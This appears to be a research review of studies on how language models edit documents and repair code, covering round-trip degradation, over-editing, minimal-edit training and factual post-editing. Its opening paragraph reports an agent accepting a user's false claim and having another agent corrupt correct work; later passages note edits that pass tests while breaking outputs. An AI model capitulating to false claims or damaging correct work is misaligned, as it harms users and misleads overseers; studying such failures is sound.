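Newer and larger models can still follow bad advice. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) tests agents whose users falsely tell them that correct work is wrong. In one case, a user pasted a line suggesting that an approved exchange rate had moved from 0.92 to 0.88, although the company's records supported 0.92. GPT-5.6-Sol accepted the claim and had a second agent change the file. The edit changed two characters, so a limit on edit size would not have stopped it. GPT-5.6-Sol admitted to a non-existent fault and damaged correct work in about 35% of its runs.

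Abdulhai and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 100 people wrote about whether money leads to happiness, 55 of them with access to GPT-4o mini. The share of neutral essays was 69% higher among those who had the model write much of their essay than among people without access. The heavy users said their essays were less creative and less in their own voice, yet they were about as satisfied with them. This is a reason to be cautious about the finding that readers prefer rewrites, because even the writer may be content with a version that no longer sounds like them. But people chose how heavily to use the model, and those with weaker opinions may have been more willing to let it write for them.

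### Editing a document and then undoing the edit

Laban and colleagues tested larger models on longer documents. Their benchmark of edits and reversals is called DELEGATE-52. In one task, a model receives the accounts of a charity called Hack Club and splits them into separate files by type of expense. In a new session, with no memory of the first, the model merges the files back into one list in date order. If s is the original document, the returned document is

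ŝ = M(M(s, forward instruction), backward instruction)

where M is the model. The program for that field then scores ŝ against s on a scale from 0 to 100, so nobody has to write out the correct answer for the intermediate step.

The method can't show which of the two steps caused an error. A model that does only part of the first task also scores better than it should, because a partial change is easier to undo. GPT-5.4 reviewed 12,409 steps and judged that the models had attempted the instruction in 94% of them, but only partly in 17%, so the scores may be slightly too high.

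The benchmark has 310 sets of documents in 52 fields, from Python code and accounting to crystallography and weaving patterns. A typical set has 2,000 to 5,000 tokens for the model to work on, plus documents on related subjects that it should ignore. Each of 19 models made ten successive round trips, or 20 edits. The table shows five of the models. A severe failure is a single round trip that lowers the score by at least 10 points.

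| Model | Score after 2 edits | Score after 20 edits | Runs with a severe failure by edit 2 | Runs with a severe failure by edit 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 80.9 | 7% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2 | 73.1 | 14% | 50% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3 | 71.5 | 14% | 55% |
| GPT-4.1 | 88.9 | 49.5 | 25% | 80% |
| GPT-4o | 45.6 | 14.7 | 77% | 96% |

After 20 edits, the three best models had lost about 25% of the content on average, and the 19 models as a group had lost about half. These figures got most of the attention, but the scores after two edits are more relevant to a corrector that revises a draft once. At that point, the best models had lost between 3 and 6 points, or very roughly 1.5 to 3 points per edit.

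That is a little below the hypothetical 5%, but the damage is spread far less evenly than it would be if every sentence had the same chance of being damaged. Severe failures account for more than 80% of the points lost. The first round trip did little harm in most runs, but GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 each seriously damaged about one document in seven. An operator who could detect the badly damaged documents and restore the originals would avoid most of the loss without limiting how much the corrector may change.

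Longer documents degraded more. In a separate test on five fields, GPT-5.4 scored 97 after two edits on documents of about 1,000 tokens and 90 on documents of about 10,000. After 20 edits, the scores were 91 and 60. A corrector that has to rewrite part of a long report would do better to rewrite only the affected section.

Repeating the same edits was less harmful than varying them. GPT-5.4 ended at 87 after repeating one pair of edits ten times, compared with 67 when the tasks varied. This is mildly reassuring about correctors that revise the same draft for several rounds, since those rounds resemble one another, but their errors can still accumulate.

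How much the models lost depended heavily on the kind of document. Of the 19 models, 17 completed the Python tasks with almost no loss. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model overall, scored at least 98 after 20 edits in only 11 of the 52 fields. The models generally did worse on ordinary prose than on repetitive, highly structured files. This is a problem for corrective models, because most of the drafts they handle are prose.

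DELEGATE-52 probably overstates what a corrector would lose by regenerating a document to fix one fault, because its tasks are all transformations, and copying is easier than rearranging. Splitting a ledger by category or converting its amounts to euros affects nearly every entry, whereas correcting one wrong amount affects a single line and leaves the rest to be copied. Laban and colleagues found some support for this in GPT-5.2's results, where tasks that involved splitting, merging or classifying scored lower and tasks that involved local string changes scored higher. But the correlations were tiny (−0.08 for splitting and merging, and 0.07 for string changes), so the type of operation explains less than 1% of the variation.

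Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* calls the benchmark a stress test and adds that commercial systems can reduce such losses by checking the results. A software developer's blog post, *the hidden corruption tax of ai delegation*, argues similarly that programmers dealt with careless human colleagues by running automatic checks on every change and should do the same with models. Automatic checks work well for code, but an essay has no equivalent of a failing test. A checker would have had to understand the student's argument to notice that Claude had reversed it.

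Newer models probably lose less than these did. GPT-5.4, released sixteen months after the version of GPT-4o in the table, had a final score almost five times as high. But later work still finds the same kind of difficulty. *DocOps* (2026), a benchmark of 210 tasks on files in their native formats, reports that agents perform substantially worse when they have to track changes over many steps and preserve a document's structure.

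### Missing content and altered content

A model can lose content by leaving it out or by getting it wrong. Laban and colleagues separated the two by counting elements, such as the ingredients in a recipe or the entries in a ledger. They did this in 38 fields where such counts make sense:

coverage = min(elements returned / elements in the original, 1)

deletion = 1 − coverage

corruption = coverage − score

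Suppose a recipe has ten ingredients, the model returns eight, and the program scores the result 0.6. Coverage is 0.8, so deletion accounts for 0.2 of the 0.4 loss and corruption for the other 0.2.

Deletion made up 70% to 73% of the loss for the weakest models, GPT-4o and GPT-5 Nano, but 22% to 27% for Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The formula somewhat understates deletion, because a model that drops one ingredient and invents another still returns the right number of ingredients. The difference between models was smaller in a second analysis, which sorted individual failures by type. There, deletion's share ranged from 28% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 43% for GPT-4o and GPT-5 Chat.

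Both analyses suggest that as models improve, their remaining errors become harder to see. A reader can easily tell when half of a recipe's ingredients are missing, but may not notice that 200 grams of butter has become 800. A simple length check would catch many of GPT-4o's failures but few of Claude's. This matters for oversight because an operator who sees fewer obvious faults may check less often.

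### Why tools made the scores worse

Laban and colleagues gave four models tools to read, write and delete files and to run Python code, and all four did worse, by about 6 points on average. If patching is safer than rewriting, they should have done better, because the tools let them change part of a file and leave the rest alone.

| Model | Final score without tools | Final score with tools | Tasks edited by code alone | Tasks edited by writing out files alone |
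|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 49.5 | 40.4 | 10% | 75% |
| GPT-5.1 | 60.5 | 52.1 | 15% | 81% |
| GPT-5.2 | 66.1 | 63.4 | 39% | 47% |
| GPT-5.4 | 71.5 | 68.3 | 45% | 49% |

Their explanation is that using tools creates problems of its own. The models made 8 to 12 tool calls per task and had to read two to five times as much text, and long inputs make models less reliable. The tasks also required judgment about the content, so a short program could rarely complete them. The tools should have helped in one respect, because they let a model leave irrelevant documents unopened, and on average the models read only about a fifth of those.

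The last column of the table weakens the result as evidence against patching. The system had no command for replacing a string in place. To change one line, a model had to write a program or write out the whole file again, and the models mostly wrote out whole files. So the experiment largely compares regenerating a document with regenerating it after several extra steps. The two models that relied most on code lost about 3 points, and the other two lost 8 or 9. This difference is consistent with targeted changes doing less damage, but the two models with smaller losses are also the strongest, and four models are too few to separate these explanations.

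The result undermines the assumption that a model able to make small edits will choose to make them. A developer who wants small edits has to require them through the output format, as Shi and Li did by having their editor return only quoted strings and their replacements.

Patching formats can also produce the wrong text, even when the intended edit is correct. *Copy-as-Decode* (2026) converted known correct edits into search-and-replace commands, so that any failure came from the format. Across several collections, the commands produced the right text in only 81% to 94% of cases, because the search text sometimes occurred more than once in the document. Commands that used line numbers did not have this problem. Shi and Li's requirement that each quoted string occur exactly once would prevent such mistakes, but it would also reject some good edits.

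A high preservation score can also mean that the edits were never applied. *How Should Diffusion Language Models Edit Code?* (2026) includes a small test in which a model with 7 billion parameters wrote search-and-replace edits for sentences from Wikipedia. Only 7 of the 64 edits could be applied, which is the main reason the model preserved nearly all of the original text.

*PatchWrite* (2026) compares patching with regeneration on short AI-written articles. The researchers added content and formatting errors, then either replaced single lines or regenerated the section. Patches scored 1.00 for preservation and regeneration scored 0.00. The patches were correct by design, so the test shows what patching can preserve, but not whether a model can write good patches.

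The researchers then had a model write the patches for the same 192 faults. At first the system had to fall back on another method in 25% of cases because the model handled deleted lines incorrectly. A clearer prompt eliminated these fallbacks, but the share of accepted patches that fully fixed the fault, according to a strict check, fell from 94% to 85%.

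## Whether smaller repairs cost correctness: evidence from code

Code is the easiest place to find out whether small repairs work less often than large ones. Researchers who plant a bug already know a small repair for it, and they can run the program's tests to check whether a model's repair works, whatever its size.

### Sixty added lines for a one-line bug

Zhu and colleagues planted bugs in 400 short functions from BigCodeBench, a collection of Python tasks with tests. In one function, a boundary is off by one, and changing one line fixes it. GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and added 60, which check the input, convert data types, mask missing values and resample a curve. Both repairs pass all five tests, so the extra code wasn't needed to pass them. The researchers gave the same function to 20 models. Among those that passed on all five tries, the median number of lines added per model ranged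 from 2 to 60.

Across the 400 tasks, the models that changed the least code also tended to fix the most bugs. The study covers 50 settings, most of them a model with or without extended reasoning. When the prompt only asked for a fix, the 15 settings with an average excess edit distance (the change beyond the smallest repair) below 0.12 each passed at least 84% of the tasks, while the 15 with an excess above 0.25 each passed at most 83%. Claude Opus 4.7 without reasoning passed 92% with an excess of 0.07, while GPT-5 with high reasoning effort passed 71% with an excess of 0.44. A model that understands a bug can probably both fix it and leave the rest of the code alone, so this pattern doesn't show that smaller edits cause success. But if keeping repairs small made them much less likely to be correct, one would expect the opposite pattern.

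To see what the extra edits were, the researchers collected 530 repairs by five models, each of which passed the tests and had an excess of at least 0.5. GPT-5.5 sorted the repairs into types, and a repair could belong to more than one.

| Type of over-editing | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Defensive checks | 64% | GPT-5.5 adds JSON parsing and checks for infinite values |
| Rewritten data flow | 63% | DeepSeek V3.2 replaces a simple count of fruit with its own dictionaries and loops |
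| Changed outputs or side effects | 35% | GPT-5.5 writes one JSON array instead of one record per line |
| Added features | 24% | DeepSeek V3.2 adds a legend, a grid and extra lines to a plot |
| Backup resources | 3% | GPT-5.5 adds a fixed list of common words |

The changed outputs are the most worrying. GPT-5.5's repair passed the tests, but another program that reads the file one record per line would probably fail on its single array. Counting such a repair as correct understates the harm a large edit can do.

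Models over-edit even when fixing bugs they can usually repair. Of the six bug types that provoked the most over-editing, wrong slice boundaries, which select the wrong part of a list, had both the highest pass rate (87%) and the largest excess (0.35). Zhu and colleagues suggest that such a bug makes the surrounding code look unreliable, so the model tries to make the whole function robust.

With the plain prompt, more reasoning slightly reduced excess edits for most of the models compared, but it made GPT-5.5's repairs considerably more complex. In the Qwen2.5-Coder family, which runs from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, larger models generally fixed more bugs, but excess editing rose from 0.108 at 14 billion parameters to 0.127 at 32 billion.

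### Asking for a smaller repair

The plain prompt ended by asking the model to fix and complete the function. A second version added "but keep as much of the original code as possible". Across the 50 settings, the added instruction reduced the average excess from 0.195 to 0.131 and raised the average pass rate from 81.5% to 83.7% (2.3 points before rounding). The excess fell in every setting, and the pass rate rose in 40 of them. The pass rate rose by almost 9 points for GPT-5.4 with reasoning but fell by almost 4 for DeepSeek R1.

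Zhu and colleagues also tried other wordings on Qwen3-14B. Asking for the smallest possible patch reduced the excess from 0.123 to 0.035 and raised the pass rate from 79.0% to 80.8%. A limit of three edited lines reduced the excess to 0.024, with a pass rate of 79.3%. The limit did little harm to correctness because none of the planted bugs needed changes to more than two lines, but it would have ruled out every correct repair of a fault that needed ten.

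Other models have responded less well to similar requests. Ke, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *QiMeng-PRepair*, asked GPT-4 to make minimal changes to faulty code in Verilog, a language for designing computer chips, and its pass rate fell from 70% to 56%. The same request raised Gemini 2.0 Flash's pass rate from 57% to 68%. When Yang and colleagues asked DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B for minimal fixes to real Java bugs, its pass rate rose from 5.8% to 8.3%, but its successful patches were no smaller, averaging 149 edited characters compared with 143 without the request.

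Even models that follow the instruction to edit minimally could improve a lot. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (Chai, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gave models this instruction and tested them on 5,751 programs with up to four planted one-line bugs each, and on 484 with bugs that span several lines, some of them in files from real software projects. The scores adapt precision and recall from grammar correction. Precision is the share of edited lines that were needed, with an allowance of one or two extra lines per bug, and recall is the share of bugs fixed. To measure recall, a script takes the correct code, replaces the known fix for one bug with the model's nearest edits, and runs the tests.

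| Model | Test set | Edit precision | Bug recall | Programs passing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | One-line | 71% | 84% | 78% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | One-line | 72% | 81% | 76% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking | One-line | 45% | 71% | 79% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex | One-line | 40% | 72% | 76% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Multi-line | 78% | 86% | 85% |
| GPT-5.5 | Multi-line | 61% | 83% | 84% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Multi-line | 78% | 83% | 76% |

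The link between restraint and success in Zhu and colleagues' results largely disappears here. GPT-5.1-Codex and Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed equally often with very different precision. GPT-5.5 edited less precisely than Claude Opus 4.7 but passed more often, while Gemini 3.1 Pro did well on both. A model can evidently repair code by either route. (GPT-5.1-Codex's recall is lower than its pass rate partly because a rewrite can work as a whole even if its pieces fail when a program tests them separately.)

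Chai and colleagues inspected a sample of repairs that failed the tests even though some of the edits were right. In 39% of these, the model fixed every planted bug but introduced a new error. In 31%, it made no unnecessary edits but missed a bug, and in the remaining 29% it both missed a bug and made unnecessary or harmful edits. So changing too much and changing too little both cause failures, at roughly similar rates.

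Without the instruction to edit minimally, precision and recall fell for every model tested, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's precision fell by 40 points. Giving models up to three more attempts raised their pass rates but mostly left precision unchanged or made it worse. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had a precision of only about 50%, even though it could run the tests and read the errors.

### Training with a penalty for large edits

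An operator has to repeat an instruction in every prompt, and some models ignore it. Training could make restraint the default. Zhu and colleagues compared four ways of training Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open model, on 4,141 programs with between one and ten planted bugs:

- **Supervised fine-tuning.** The model imitates the known smallest repair.
- **Rejection sampling.** The model writes eight repairs for each program and learns to imitate the three working ones with the smallest edits.
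- **Preference training.** From the same eight, the model learns to prefer the working repair with the smallest edit to the one with the largest.
- **Reinforcement learning.** The model writes 16 repairs for each program and receives a reward for each.

The reward is

0.1 − excess edit distance, if the repair passes the tests

−0.2, if it fails

A working repair with an excess of 0.3 therefore earns −0.2, the same as a broken one, and a working repair with a larger excess earns even less. The reward strongly favors small edits even below that point. Suppose a rewrite with an excess of 0.2 is certain to work, so it earns −0.1. A minimal edit that works with probability q earns 0.1q − 0.2(1 − q) on average, which is better whenever q is above one third. Few operators would give up a program that certainly works for a one-in-three chance of one that works with a smaller edit.

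In practice, this harsh reward did little damage. The table shows results on the kinds of bug used in training and on 20 new kinds, such as swapping a program's "min" for "max". The last column is the score on LiveCodeBench, a general programming test on which the untrained model scored 32.6%.

| Training method | Passed, familiar bugs | Passed, new bugs | Excess, new bugs | General programming |
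|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 93.2% | 45.8% | −0.008 | 17.7% |
| Rejection sampling | 78.2% | 78.0% | 0.107 | 25.7% |
| Preference training | 75.2% | 78.7% | 0.092 | 28.0% |
| Reinforcement learning | 80.2% | 78.2% | 0.050 | 33.2% |

Supervised fine-tuning seems to have taught the model to reverse particular bugs. The fine-tuned model failed on more than half of the programs with new bugs and lost almost half of its general programming score. Its successful repairs changed little more than necessary, but that measure excludes the failed ones, so it is not a reason to prefer supervised fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning produced small edits on unfamiliar bugs without any loss of general ability.

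A second version of the experiment, with one bug per program, includes the untrained model, which had a pass rate of 74.5% on programs with new bugs and an excess of 0.089. Reinforcement learning reduced the excess to 0.024 and left the pass rate about the same, at 75.3%. Preference training reduced the excess to 0.013, but the pass rate fell to 64.0%. Training a model to make smaller edits can therefore reduce correctness, depending on the training method.

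Ke and colleagues' reward is gentler. A broken repair earns 0 and a working one earns

1 − β × penalty

The penalty ranges from 0 to 1 and is larger for repairs that change more than the model's other working attempts at the same program. It applies only if enough of the model's attempts at that program work, so the model has to learn to fix a program before it learns to make smaller changes. In the main setting, the penalty's weight, β, is 0.05 and at least 80% of the attempts must work. Every working repair then earns at least 0.95, and no broken repair can score higher. The method doesn't require knowing the smallest repair in advance.

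The table shows their results for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. A "small" repair passes the tests and changes no more than the reference repair does.

| Training | Python, passed | Python, passed and small | Verilog, passed | Verilog, passed and small |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3% | 60.7% | 57.4% | 36.7% |
| Reward for correctness only | 89.8% | 47.4% | 68.4% | 8.5% |
| Reward for correctness and small edits | 91.2% | 81.6% | 68.7% | 68.1% |

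Rewarding only correctness made the model better at repairing code but much worse at keeping its edits small. In one example, a function rounds halves towards zero when it should round them away from zero, so −14.5 becomes −14 instead of −15. The model trained only for correctness rewrote the function, but its version still returns −14. The model trained with the penalty changed the two faulty lines.

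The Verilog figures probably overstate how well the method works, because the test programs came from the same collection as the training programs. But the benefit carried over between languages to some extent. After training on Python for correctness alone, the model's pass rate on Verilog fell from 57% to 49%, but it stayed stable when training included the penalty.

Too strong a penalty reduces correctness. When Ke and colleagues raised β from 0.05 to 0.25, the pass rate on Python fell from 91.2% to 88.8%. Even with the mild penalty, a smaller 3-billion-parameter model scored about 1.5 points lower on Python than it did when rewarded for correctness alone.

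Yang and colleagues' PAFT reaches a similar result without reinforcement learning. This form of supervised fine-tuning compares each faulty program with its corrected version and gives double weight to the parts they share, so the model learns above all to copy what was right. On Defects4J, a collection of real Java bugs, DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B had a pass rate of 10.1% after PAFT and 6.1% after ordinary fine-tuning, with average edits of 81 and 94 characters. PAFT also changes the order of the training examples and trains the model on the prompt as well as the answer. With those changes held fixed, doubling the weight raised the pass rate from 8.3% to 10.1%. Raising the weight further, to quadruple, lowered the pass rate to 8.2% and made the edits longer, perhaps because the model had learned too little about the parts that needed changing.

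### How far planted bugs resemble real ones

Real repairs are often larger than the one- or two-token changes that undo most of Zhu and colleagues' planted bugs. PAFT's training data is 1,535 corrected programs from a programming-tutoring collection, where the median correction adds or deletes 11 lines and about 5% add or delete more than 50. Zhu and colleagues also leave out refactoring (reorganising working code) and adding features, because both require broad changes.

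A test made of tiny bugs can show that keeping edits small does little harm to correctness when a tiny repair exists, but it can't show what happens when none does. In one variant of the training experiment, even a reward based on edit size alone produced a pass rate of 77.5%, almost as high as the full reward's 78.2%. The researchers attribute this largely to how they built the data, since a correct program is always a very small edit away.

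Zhu and colleagues tested their models on real Defects4J bugs, each within a single method (a named block of a Java program). Training for small edits shrank the 4-billion-parameter model's average edit from 52 tokens to 35, while its pass rate went from 7.4% to 7.0%. The 14-billion-parameter model's average edit shrank from 40 tokens to 35, and its pass rate went from 14.9% to 14.5%. These small drops are somewhat reassuring, but both models failed on at least 85% of the bugs with or without the training, and the bugs that need large repairs may well be among those failures.

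### Throwing the program away

In the planted-bug tests, almost all of the faulty program is correct. But if a model wrote the program itself, its whole approach may be wrong, so asking for a new program could work better than any repair. Researchers call this resampling, and it goes further than a free rewrite because the model never sees the failed draft.

A fair comparison between repairing a program and writing a new one has to allow both methods the same number of attempts, since a second try improves the odds either way. Olausson, Inala and colleagues (2023) made this comparison with models of the time in *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?* On 300 programming problems, GPT-4 wrote ten programs and repaired each failure once, for up to 20 programs in all. It solved 5% more problems this way than with 20 fresh programs. With two initial programs and ten repairs of each,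 it solved 3% fewer than with the same number of fresh ones. Varied first drafts helped more than repeated repairs, probably because one of them was more likely to be nearly right. GPT-4's ability to diagnose faults also limited its repairs. When people explained the faults instead, the share of its repairs that worked rose from 33% to 53%.

Verma (2026), in *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, separated the effect of seeing the failed program from the effect of seeing the test results. Small models had up to eight retries on each of 378 Python tasks. In the first condition, they saw only the original task. In the second, they saw their failed program and a notice that it was wrong. In the third, they also saw which test had failed and how. Arimbur (2026), in *How Many Tries Does It Take?*, compared repair with resampling on larger models and 164 tasks, with five attempts each. The table compares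 fresh programs with repairs that used test results.

| Study | Model | Solved by repair | Solved by resampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verma | Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B | 68.8% | 74.9% |
| Verma | Qwen2.5-Coder 3B | 73.5% | 77.8% |
| Verma | Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 81.0% | 82.0% |
| Arimbur | Llama 3.1 8B | 76.8% | 79.9% |
| Arimbur | Qwen3 32B | 92.7% | 92.7% |
| Arimbur | Llama 4 Scout | 89.6% | 86.0% |
| Arimbur | Llama 3.3 70B | 93.3% | 90.9% |

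Resampling does better than repair for the small models, while repair does as well or better for the larger ones. The gaps for the larger models are small, with a difference of four problems for Llama 3.3 70B. Arimbur also used random sampling for the fresh programs but not for the repairs, so the two conditions differ in more than the model's input.

Whether repair uses less compute than resampling depends on how one counts it. Arimbur found that repair used fewer tokens for every model, and less than half as many for Llama 3.3 70B. But repair stopped as soon as a program passed, while the resampling total includes five programs for every task. In Verma's experiment, both methods stopped at the first success, and resampling used the least compute at every size.

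Verma attributes the small models' trouble to anchoring. A model shown its failed program wrote a nearly identical one in 33% to 68% of retries, compared with 2% to 14% when it started afresh. Giving the model the test results made no measurable difference compared with telling it only that the program was wrong. Adding solved examples from other tasks to the prompt did no harm, which suggests that the trouble came from the failed program itself rather than the longer prompt.

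Anchoring did the most harm when the first attempts were worst. DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B got only 20% of the tasks right at first, and showing it its failed attempts lowered its final score by 14 points compared with resampling. Qwen2.5-Coder 7B got 71% right at first and lost 2 points. This helps reconcile the two kinds of study, because a program with one planted bug is nearly right and worth staying close to, while a weak model's failed attempt is usually too far from right. A corrector that edits a strong model's output therefore has more reason to patch, unless that model's few remaining errors are the deep kind that Li's hypothesis predicts.

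Three other comparisons count against repeated repair. *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash and two smaller models on competition-style problems, and independent attempts consistently beat attempts that built on earlier ones. In *ReCode* (2025), even models that kept the faulty program did better with independent repairs than with repairs of repairs, needing 11 calls instead of 15 to reach a 35% success rate. In *The Debugging Decay Index*, Adnan and Kuhn (2025) found that most models lose 60% to 80% of their debugging ability within two or three attempts, and they recommend clearing the conversation and starting again at that point. Some of that decline would happen even without anchoring, because models fix the easy bugs first and the hard ones remain.

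Resampling suits these tasks unusually well because the programs are short, the task description contains everything the model needs, and tests can pick out the version that works. A long program that people have maintained for years may do things that no description records, and a version written from scratch would lose them. Essays and medical answers usually have no test to run, so resampling would only replace one unchecked text with another.

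## Whether small edits remove factual errors

A model that corrects factual text has no tests to run, so it relies on evidence such as a web page, a news article or a company's own documents. The size of its edits matters only once it has found the right evidence.

### Editing only when evidence conflicts with the draft

RARR, the 2022 system that discards any revision of more than 50 characters, also limits when it edits. Gao and colleagues built it from Google Search and PaLM, a language model with 540 billion parameters. It handles a draft in four steps:

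1. PaLM writes questions that together cover everything in the draft that needs checking.
2. The system searches the web for each question and keeps the most relevant passage.
3. PaLM works out the answer that the draft implies and the answer that the passage implies, and decides whether they agree.
4. If they disagree, PaLM identifies the words at fault and revises the draft to match the passage. Otherwise the draft stays as it is.

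One sample draft states that a sleeper's nose switches between nostrils about every 45 minutes. The system finds an article that gives the interval as two hours, so it changes "45 minutes" to "2 hours" and leaves the other sentences the same.

The third step decides whether a passage should lead to a revision. When Gao and colleagues removed it, so that every passage did, preservation on answers to factual questions fell from 90% to 83%. Attribution, which measures how far the evidence supports the text, fell from 55% to 51% on an automatic scale. In one case the draft said ocean currents had brought a starfish to the Great Barrier Reef. The system had found a passage about ships' ballast water spreading invasive species in general, and without the third step it replaced the currents with ballast water. With the step in place, RARR left unchanged 90% of the drafts that evidence already supported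 almost completely.

Gao and colleagues compared RARR with two freer editors. EFEC is a smaller model trained to correct single sentences, mostly with evidence from Wikipedia. LaMDA is a Google dialogue model that revises its answers after a search. Human raters judged what share of the sentences were supported by the evidence and whether each revision kept the draft's intent.

| Drafts | Editor | Supported before | Supported after | Intent fully kept | Preservation (edit distance) |
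|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual answers | EFEC | 35.4% | 48.3% | 16.0% | 39.1% |
| Factual answers | LaMDA | 18.3% | 30.4% | 26.0% | 39.6% |
| Factual answers | RARR | 35.4% | 43.4% | 90.0% | 89.6% |
| Chains of reasoning | EFEC | 24.5% | 51.7% | 6.0% | 31.0% |
| Chains of reasoning | LaMDA | 15.8% | 27.0% | 40.0% | 46.4% |
| Chains of reasoning | RARR | 24.5% | 31.5% | 92.6% | 89.9% |

EFEC raised attribution the most, but often by discarding text. One draft named the judge who headed an Indian pay commission and said that the commission, created in 2014, had reported in 2016. EFEC returned a single sentence giving the year of creation. Evidence fully supports that sentence, but it leaves out the judge and the report. RARR corrected the draft's only error by changing 2016 to 2015.

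Even so, more than half of the sentences still lacked full support after RARR's edits. Some were too obvious for anyone to have documented, such as the statement that video games require electricity. Others were hallucinations, statements the model had invented. RARR tends to keep a claim when it finds no evidence either way. An invented detail about an obscure person may never conflict with any web page, so the gate leaves some inventions in place along with the sound text.

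A small edit also fails if the evidence is misleading. A draft correctly said that the television series *In the Heat of the Night* aired on NBC. RARR found a page advertising the series on MeTV, which shows reruns, and wrongly changed the network to MeTV.

*Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (Tie, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) tested RARR on newer models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. RARR raised average accuracy on GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, from 19% to 37%. But Self-Refine, in which a model criticises its own answer without searching for anything, raised it to 41%, so RARR's gain can't be credited only to the evidence it retrieves. The study measured final answers, not how much of the original text survived.

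### From deleting names to rewriting sentences

*Improving Factual Consistency in Summarization with Compression-Based Post-Editing* (Fabbri, Choubey and colleagues, 2022) introduces CompEdit, which is among the most restricted factual correctors. It is designed to remove names, dates and figures that appear in a summary but not in the article. A program marks these items, and a trained model writes a shorter sentence without them. In one summary, oil prices "languished at $28 a barrel", a figure missing from the article. A system that only swaps names and numbers found no suitable replacement and left the sentence unchanged. Another system, which deletes words by rule, produced "languished at a for much of the year". CompEdit's version says that prices languished for much of the year, which is grammatical but no longer gives a price.

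In short news summaries, CompEdit raised the share of names and figures that also appear in the article from 62% to 80%. It often left the names of world leaders in place and doesn't address other kinds of errors, such as a wrong verb or a false causal link.

Fabbri and colleagues found that deleting a few items from a summary worked nearly as well as rewriting it when the draft was mostly accurate, but far less well when the draft had many errors. They compared CompEdit, which deletes, with ReDRESS, which rewrites, by measuring the share of grammatical relations in a summary that the article supports. On summaries from UniLM, a fairly strong model for its time, the share rose from 83% to 90% with ReDRESS and 89% with CompEdit. On summaries from BottomUp, a weaker model, it rose from 41% to 85% with ReDRESS but only to 54% with CompEdit.

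*Correcting Diverse Factual Errors in Abstractive Summarization* (Balachandran, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2022) introduces FactEdit, which has more freedom because it writes out each sentence again and can change any part of it. To make training data, the researchers masked a phrase in a correct summary and had another model suggest ways to fill the gap. They took its less likely suggestions, which were wrong more than 90% of the time in a manual check, and trained FactEdit to restore the original.

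FactEdit, a model that corrects summaries, worked best on wrong names and verbs. On one set of summaries, it raised the share that an automatic checker judged factual by about 13 percentage points for those errors, but by only about 2 points for invented or unverifiable content. Across four older models whose summaries were almost all faulty, the share judged factual rose by 31 points on average, but at least 60% of each model's summaries were still judged faulty. FactEdit also tends to rewrite correct summaries. When it edited summaries from a model that mostly copied sentences from the article, the share judged factual fell from 93% to 90%. Balachandran and colleagues recommend a separate filter to select the summaries that need editing.

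*PURR* (Chen, Pasupat and colleagues, 2023) applied a similar idea to RARR's task. GPT-3.5 summarised web evidence and then corrupted the summary, for instance by changing a coach's years of experience. A small model learned to undo about 6,000 such corruptions using the evidence. It can change names, numbers and longer phrases, and it uses all the evidence at once, whereas RARR uses one passage at a time.

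On answers to factual questions, PURR raised the automatic attribution score from 45% to 60%, compared with 54% for RARR. It also scored slightly higher on preservation (91% against 90%), and it did better than RARR on both measures for chains of reasoning and dialogue. EFEC gained more attribution than RARR by giving up preservation, but PURR's results show that the two don't always trade off.

Chen and colleagues examined 20 answers that still had little support after PURR edited them. In 35% of them, the questions did not cover part of the answer, and in 45%, the search did not find the best evidence. The editor caused the problem in only 5%. Allowing larger edits would have done little for most of these answers, because the editor did not have the facts.

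Prompted language models have the most freedom, since they can change anything the instructions allow. In *Multi-round, Chain-of-thought Post-editing for Unfaithful Summaries*, Lee, Li and Ouyang (2025) had a model rate how faithful a summary was to its article and edit it if the rating was less than perfect, for up to five rounds. The table gives results on DeFacto, a collection of news summaries that people have also corrected. Word overlap compares the edited summary with the draft, and the factual score comes from a program that checks whether questions have the same answers in the summary as in the article.

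| Editor | Word overlap with draft | Factual score | Faulty summaries edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 1.92 | 0% |
| CompEdit | 0.98 | 2.05 | 6% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.85 | 2.33 | 94% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.82 | 2.67 | 99% |
| People | 0.76 | 2.55 | 100% |

CompEdit stayed closest to the drafts, mainly because it left 94% of the faulty ones untouched. In a second collection, it edited 77% of the faulty summaries, but its factual score rose only from 2.43 to 2.68. The four prompted models scored between 3.48 and 3.64.

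The people who corrected these summaries changed more words than any model did, so here too a very high preservation score is a sign of missed errors.

### Locating the error before editing

Lee and colleagues also tested what a model should identify before it edits. GPT-4 corrected 292 summaries under three prompts, and human judges decided whether each result was consistent with the article. When the prompt asked for both the location and the type of the error, such as "wrong name" or "not in the article", 203 results were consistent. When it asked for only the location, 191 were consistent, and when it asked for only the type, 160 were.

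This suggests that a corrector should find the faulty words first, which also makes a small edit possible. However, asking for both worked only slightly better than asking for location alone, and the judges did not see any edits made without either request.

In a further test, asking Mixtral to find the faulty words raised its factual score from 2.55 to 2.71. Supplying the words that people had marked raised it only slightly more, to 2.75, and another factual measure was lower with the human marks. The model's own choices overlapped little with the human ones, so much of the benefit seems to come from making the model search for a fault, even if it doesn't mark exactly the right words. However, Mixtral's own guesses about the type of error lowered the score to 2.46, while the correct types raised it to 2.77.

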